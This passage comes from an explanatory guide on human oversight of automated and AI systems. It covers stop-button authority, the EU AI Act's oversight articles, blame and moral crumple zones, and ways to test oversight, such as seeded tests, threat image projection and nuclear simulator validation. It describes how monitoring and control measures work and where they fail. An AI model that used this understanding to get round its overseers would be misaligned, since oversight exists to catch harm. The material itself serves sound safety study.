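Suppose three people can stop the fleet, and each has a 10% chance of missing an emergency. If any one of them can act alone and their errors are independent, all three will miss it 0.1% of the time. If two have to agree, the stop will fail 2.8% of the time, and finding the second person will take time. Restarting, however, is safer when two people have to agree. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly believing that the cause is gone, both will be wrong 0.25% of the time. This works only if they check different evidence. For example, one could inspect the aisle while the other reads the robot's records. Resetting the stop button should never restart the robots by itself.

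Where stopping is the dangerous action, the rule may need to be reversed. The crew at Three Mile Island cut the flow of emergency cooling water because they wrongly thought the reactor's coolant system was too full. A plant might reasonably require a second person to confirm such a step, if it is safe to wait.

The people who can command a system may be hard to reach when they are needed, as emergency crews found during the San Francisco blackout. Emergency access gives temporary permission to someone who doesn't normally have it. In the warehouse, it should only let that person stop the system, expire after a few minutes and notify a manager immediately. It should also record who used it and why, which can't prevent misuse but makes it harder to hide.

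People also hesitate to stop the system if they expect to be punished for a mistake. After an unnecessary stop, warehouse managers should first check whether a confusing alert or display caused it.

### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act makes some of these precautions mandatory for "high-risk" systems, including software used in recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the official text on human oversight.

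Paragraph 1 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Under paragraph 2, this oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain despite the Act's other requirements. Under paragraph 3, oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system), or do both.

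Paragraph 4 lists what the people assigned to oversight must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The examples in the table use hypothetical software that ranks job applicants.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for problems | Know that the software handles career breaks badly, and notice when older applicants' scores suddenly drop |
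| (b) | Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output | Read some applications before looking at their scores |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know that a score of 80 doesn't mean an 80% chance of succeeding in the job |
| (d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview an applicant whom the software rejected |
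| (e) | Intervene, or use a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state | Halt the ranking and pass the applications to staff |

Point (b) requires only awareness, which is a low standard. In the overreliance experiments, people who knew they were looking for an AI's mistakes still missed many of them. Points (d) and (e) are both necessary because they work on different scales. Someone who can reverse only one rejection at a time can do little if the software has misread 5,000 applications overnight.

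Paragraph 5 adds a rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. But the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. The exception could remove the second check where a false match might lead to an arrest.

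Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, as the AI Act defines the term, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. A deployer therefore needs someone who can decide to suspend use, even if the person overseeing the system can't.

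### When these duties apply

An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit, education and policing, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts (Legal 500, *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, 2026). Legislators blamed late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, but chose fixed dates that don't depend on when the standards are ready. A system on the market before the relevant date is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly.

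In May 2026, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. Companies can't avoid the category by adding a human reviewer, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high risk AI systems* explains that a reviewer doesn't change the system's purpose or the area in which people use it. Oversight is one of the requirements for high-risk systems, so adding it can't exempt a system from the category. The draft was open for comment until 23 June and isn't binding, according to Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission also planned separate guidelines for 2026 on the high-risk requirements and on deployers' obligations, according to *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

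### Can an operator without a stop button satisfy the law?

A company might let an operator watch a high-risk system through a read-only display and give someone else the power to stop it. Article 14 refers to "natural persons" in the plural, and Article 26 lets deployers organise their own staff. Neither article explicitly requires every overseer to hold every power. Gaube and colleagues also say that organisations often spread oversight across several people. For example, an operator monitors single outputs while an expert reviews borderline cases.

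But Article 26 requires the people assigned to oversight to have the necessary authority, and a read-only operator has none over the system. The most plausible reading is that a team can comply if it includes someone who is on duty, understands the system and can stop it in time. A company probably doesn't comply if it assigns oversight only to the read-only operator while the manager who can stop the system is asleep at home. This reading is untested because the duties don't apply yet.

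A simpler solution is to let the operator stop the system but give it no other commands. In the warehouse example, this shortens the response from 46 seconds to 15. The company would still have to consider what a mistaken or malicious stop could do.

### Do oversight rules legitimise flawed systems?

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies expect of them, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. The policies therefore give agencies a false sense of security and help to legitimise flawed or controversial systems. When such a system causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who was supposed to catch the error.

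Green proposes that an agency must justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's justification and evidence before it could adopt the system.

The AI Act partly answers this criticism. It treats oversight as one requirement among several, and under the draft guidelines a company can't avoid the others by adding a human reviewer. How well people can oversee a system also depends on the task. Seeing that a robot is about to hit someone is much easier than judging whether a defendant's risk score is fair. Green's survey concerned government decisions, not warehouse robots.

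These replies don't remove the need for evidence that a particular arrangement works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) describes possible compliance tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist could confirm that a stop button exists, but Green's objection still applies if regulators ask for nothing more. They would also need to know whether people notice the problem and press the button in time.

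### Who takes the blame?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how blame can fall on a person who had little control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Elish's examples include Three Mile Island, where a misleading display and poor training contributed to what many people called operator error. Gaube and colleagues warn of the same danger when an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

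A crash in Tempe, Arizona, supports this argument but also shows its limits. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The NTSB found that the safety driver had been looking at a phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its drivers badly and doing too little about their complacency. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

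The driver had a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber had designed a job that required people to watch for rare failures for long periods, and Bainbridge had warned in 1983 that people do this badly. Blaming only the driver would leave that design in place for the next driver.

The AI Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, not on individual operators. This gives companies a reason to design the job properly, but it doesn't stop an employer from disciplining an operator or a prosecutor from charging one. A written time budget would give the operator some protection. If the budget allows the operator 15 seconds to stop the system and the collision was 4 seconds away, the company can't reasonably claim that the operator should have prevented it.

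## How can an oversight interface be tested?

A time budget that gives an operator 15 seconds to stop a robot is a guess until someone measures how long operators take. Companies often measure other things because the data are easier to collect. They can survey operators about whether they like a new display, but people can like a change that doesn't help them. When the Israeli hospital let nurses set alarm limits, confidence rose in the adult unit but the response rate didn't. Counting the alerts each operator handles is worse, because an operator who closes every alert unread will handle the most.

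Better measures concern what happens to real problems.

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Share of real problems caught | Problems the operator dealt with correctly, divided by all that occurred, including those that raised no alert |
| Time to notice | From the start of the problem to the operator's first response |
| Time to correct decision | From the start of the problem to the right choice of action |
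| Wrong interventions | How often the operator stops or changes something that was working properly |
| Workload | The share of the shift that alerts take up, or the operator's own rating of the effort |
| Performance after quiet | The same measures for the first problem after several uneventful weeks |

No single measure is enough. An operator who stops a robot at every alert will catch many problems but also make many wrong interventions. Average solution times can also mislead, because they exclude the faults that operators fail to solve. Suppose operators solve nine of ten faults with one display, in 60 seconds on average, and five of ten with another, in 20 seconds. The second display looks three times as fast, perhaps only because its users missed the five hardest faults. Comparing the share of all faults solved within a set time limit avoids this error.

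To calculate the share of problems caught, a company has to know how many were missed. Nobody has a complete list of missed problems in normal work, so testers create some problems themselves.

### Threat image projection

A seeded test inserts a known problem into normal work and records whether the operator finds it. Anthropic ran one by planting a dangerous command among its testers' approval requests. Airports have used seeded tests for much longer. Their system, threat image projection, adds a recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other prohibited item to the image of a passenger's bag. When the screener reports a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a test. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added item.

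Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), analysed 1.2 million threat image projection tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many tests it takes before a screener's score reflects skill more than luck. After about 100 tests, 70% of the variation in scores came from real differences between screeners. They recommend at least 80% if a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining, which took 214 tests on average to reach.

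The number of tests needed for a reliable score rose as the tests became easier for the screeners. In the last six months of the study, an 80% reliable score required 324 tests, and 82% of the screeners had taken fewer. When nearly everyone scores above 90%, a test can't separate good screeners from very good ones. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images before scores get that high.

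A warehouse that gave each operator one seeded test a week would need about two years to reach 100 tests per operator. It should therefore use the combined results to judge the display or the team, not to rank individual operators.

Buser and colleagues also compared the scores with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79% of these items, and those with better scores on the projected images caught more. A score one standard deviation higher would raise the chance of catching an item from 79% to about 85%. The scores are useful for comparing groups of screeners, but they overstate how many real threats screeners would catch, because screeners found a larger share of the projected items than of the real ones.

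Seeded tests can also show when performance declines. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss security research centre, describes a study in which screeners' hit rate began to fall after ten minutes of heavy work. It fell by 2% at first, then faster as the shift went on.

### Sixty tests without a miss

Suppose operators at a warehouse catch all 60 problems planted to test them. Their true miss rate could still be about 5%, because operators who miss one problem in 20 have a 4.6% chance (0.95⁶⁰) of catching 60 in a row.

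In general, if the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of no misses in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is the same rule that limits what a clean sample of closed alerts can prove. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude that an operation is safe because none of their patients has suffered a particular complication. It credits a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?*

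A single miss in 60 tests raises the upper limit on the miss rate from 5% to about 8%. The tests also have to be independent and resemble real problems. Giving one operator the same blocked-aisle fault 60 times in one morning shows little about how the night shift would handle a failed brake.

### Tests that look like tests

If tests look artificial, operators may learn to recognise them instead of real problems. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), 51 screeners rated 600 X-ray images from their airport to which software had added a threat item. They judged that 34% either contained a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe, or showed an implausible scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the item had been added to loose objects in a tray, compared with 8% for a bag or suitcase.

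Visible flaws seem to distort scores only slightly. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) had 83 other screeners search the same 600 images, with and without the projected items. Items that lay at an odd angle to everything around them were easier to find, but items that seemed to pass through other objects were not. The researchers estimated that without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would rise from 11.7% to 12.8%.

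Familiarity with the test images is harder to rule out. Hit rates at the airport that Buser and colleagues studied rose over the four years, either because the screeners improved or because they had seen the images before. The airport had two collections of about 1,000 images each and replaced at least 10% of them a year, while the average screener took 345 tests every six months. Testers in other workplaces can reduce this problem by varying the time, place and details of each fault, and can detect it by checking whether operators do worse on faults they have never seen.

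Seeding also changes the behaviour it measures. People miss more targets when targets are rare. The airport added a prohibited item to about 3% of bags, far more than would otherwise contain one. This helps screeners stay alert, which is one reason airports do it. But a company that runs frequent tests for a month and then stops can't assume its operators will keep catching as many problems.

### When someone mistakes a test for an emergency

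The tester has to reveal the test before the operator's response can affect anyone else. A false reactor reading might lead an operator to shut down the plant, and a false cardiac alarm might draw a nurse away from a patient who needs help. In airport screening, a screener who reports a projected image of a bomb learns that it was a test before anyone evacuates the terminal. In the warehouse, the fault could appear on a robot that is actually parked in the workshop, so commands to it do nothing. The shift leader should know about the test and be able to end it at once if a real problem arises. Where even a short distraction could hurt someone, the test should be run in a simulator.

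Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever encounter projected threats may assume a bag is safe once the system reports that it contains no test item. Occasional covert tests with real objects counter this habit. The interface should also display "this was not a test; keep investigating" instead of only "not a test".

Where the tester inserts a fault determines which parts of the system are tested. A false sensor reading tests the detector, the display and the operator together, while a ready-made alert tests only what happens after detection. If operators catch 95% of ready-made alerts but the detector misses 20% of real faults, they can catch only about 76% of all faults, unless they notice some without an alert.

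### Rehearsing accidents in a nuclear control room

Nuclear plants test the whole control room through integrated system validation. *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2012) sets out the criteria that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to review this process. Engineers first check that the crew has every display and control it needs and that each one follows design guidelines. Crews then work through accidents and ordinary operations on a simulator to show whether everything works together.

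The NRC wants the simulator to match the planned control room in its alarms, displays, procedures, lighting, noise and the delay before a reading arrives. Participants should resemble the people who will run the plant, such as licensed operators, rather than engineers or trainers. They should not belong to the design organisation, have joined earlier evaluations or have been picked for being especially good. The team running the test must not have worked on the design.

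Scenarios have to include difficult cases as well as textbook accidents. One type presents a sudden rush of signals after a quiet period, and others test crews when they are tired or overloaded. The testers also script the answers of anyone the crew might phone, so that no crew gets more help than another.

A company needs to set the measures and acceptance criteria for each scenario before the test. Otherwise it could decide, after a crew takes eight minutes, that eight minutes was acceptable. The measures cover the state of the plant and the crew's actions, understanding of the situation and workload. A criterion can come from an engineering calculation, the performance of an existing control room or expert judgement. Some measures are pass/fail, and if a crew fails one, the company has to resolve the problem before the design is accepted. Others help to explain why a crew struggled.

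The NRC also asks for a pilot test with different people, and for a margin of error because performance in a real plant may vary more than in the test. It warns that crews may try harder because they know someone is watching, and that testers may unintentionally give them hints.

A simulator session is a much stronger test than a survey or a checklist, but it cannot reproduce months of uneventful work, and the crew arrives expecting something to go wrong. It is better to use seeded tests in normal work to find out whether operators notice the first sign of trouble, and simulators to find out what they do next.

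### What the Dagstuhl seminar proposed

Researchers in computing, psychology, law and philosophy met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German conference centre, in the summer of 2025 to discuss human oversight of AI. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, summarise the proposals. One working group suggested measuring four things:

- **The organisation**, including its records, costs and overall results.
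- **The overseers**, including their knowledge, motivation, efficiency and mental workload.
- **The AI system**, by comparing its performance with and without oversight.
- **The supporting technology**, including how well it detects problems and how easily people can interpret it.

For interventions, the group proposed measuring how long a problem takes to resolve and whether people follow the agreed procedures. It also recommended comparing interfaces and combining numerical results with qualitative evidence, such as interviews.

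The most informative test compares a system's results with and without oversight, because overseers can make a system worse. Suppose an AI model gets 900 of 1,000 decisions right. Its overseers correct half of the 100 mistakes but wrongly overturn 6% of the correct decisions. They fix 50 errors and introduce 54, which makes the results slightly worse, although counting only the corrected errors would make the overseers look useful.

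The working group's summary doesn't include target values or identify the most important measures. The participants planned further work, including software to make oversight testable.

### The "Keeping an Eye on AI" framework

The seminar also led to *Keeping an Eye on AI*, in which Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three increasingly demanding ways to achieve this. In a handover, a person takes control when the AI fails. In error detection, the person also has to recognise wrong outputs. In synergy, the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. These need different tests. A drill with a stop button can test a handover, but it doesn't show whether anyone would notice a plausible wrong answer.

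The framework separates the task from its oversight. An organisation uses the template to describe both in terms of people, technology, goals and rules, and then explains how overseers monitor the system, assess risks, decide what to do and intervene. It can repeat this for up to three layers: real-time oversight, longer-term "systemic" oversight, and compliance with laws and contracts.

Gaube and colleagues' air traffic example concerns software that predicts traffic, flight paths and possible collisions, and recommends ways to avoid them.

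| Layer | Who oversees | What they monitor | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Controllers and their supervisors | Alerts and predicted paths, which they compare with radar and other evidence | Accept, change or override a recommendation, or switch off a faulty function |
| Systemic | Experienced controllers, safety engineers and developers | Error patterns, incident reports and records of how the software made each prediction | Change the software or move to a backup system |
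| Compliance | Compliance officers and auditors | Audits, incident reports and safety records | Demand evidence, order corrections or suspend a system |

In the example, real-time oversight could fail because controllers have too much work or because it is unclear whether a controller or a supervisor is responsible. For the systemic layer, the software would record details, such as the wind estimates behind a prediction, so that experts could trace an error to its cause.

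The example measures success mainly by the number and severity of safety incidents, and then by late arrivals. Serious incidents are rare in air traffic control, so a year without one is weak evidence that oversight works. The example also calls for recording software errors that cause no incident. That record would be more useful if it showed what share of the errors controllers caught, and how quickly.

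Gaube and colleagues' framework has had only a feasibility test, in which teams of the paper's own co-authors filled in the template for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this usefully revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The paper doesn't report testing whether organisations that use the template catch more errors or cause less harm. A modest first step would be to give outside teams an oversight plan with ten deliberate flaws and compare how many they find with and without the template.

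### A trial of two alert displays

Suppose a company with several warehouses wants to know whether grouping related alerts helps operators catch more faults than its current list does. It assigns 30 operators at random to each display and gives everyone two weeks to practise. Over the next ten weeks, each operator gets six seeded faults and 12 harmless events that look similar. Five of the faults arrive at unpredictable times in the first six weeks. The sixth follows at least three weeks without a seeded fault.

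The main outcome is the share of faults that operators handle correctly within two minutes. The company has the responses scored by someone who doesn't know which display each operator used. It also records the time to notice each fault, wrong interventions during the harmless events, and operators' workload. Before the trial, it decides how many extra wrong interventions it would accept in return for catching more faults.

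The number of operators depends on the smallest improvement worth detecting. If operators catch a share *p*₁ of faults with the current list and *p*₂ with the new display, the number of independent tests each group needs is about

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The 7.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, with a 5% risk of a false positive if there is no difference. For an improvement from 70% to 85%, *n* is 118.

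But six tests of the same operator aren't fully independent, because a careful operator will tend to do well on all of them. If the correlation between one operator's results is 0.1, the company needs 1 + (6 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.5 times as many tests, or 177 per group. Thirty operators tested on six faults each provide 180. Detecting an improvement from 70% to only 75% would take more than 300 operators per group, so studies of agent interfaces with 12 participants can easily miss a useful improvement.

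The trial measures performance after a quiet period much less precisely, because each group provides only 30 results for the sixth fault. It would reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 50% against 83%. To detect a smaller one, the company would have to run the trial for longer or combine its results with those of other companies, because adding more seeded faults would make the weeks less quiet.
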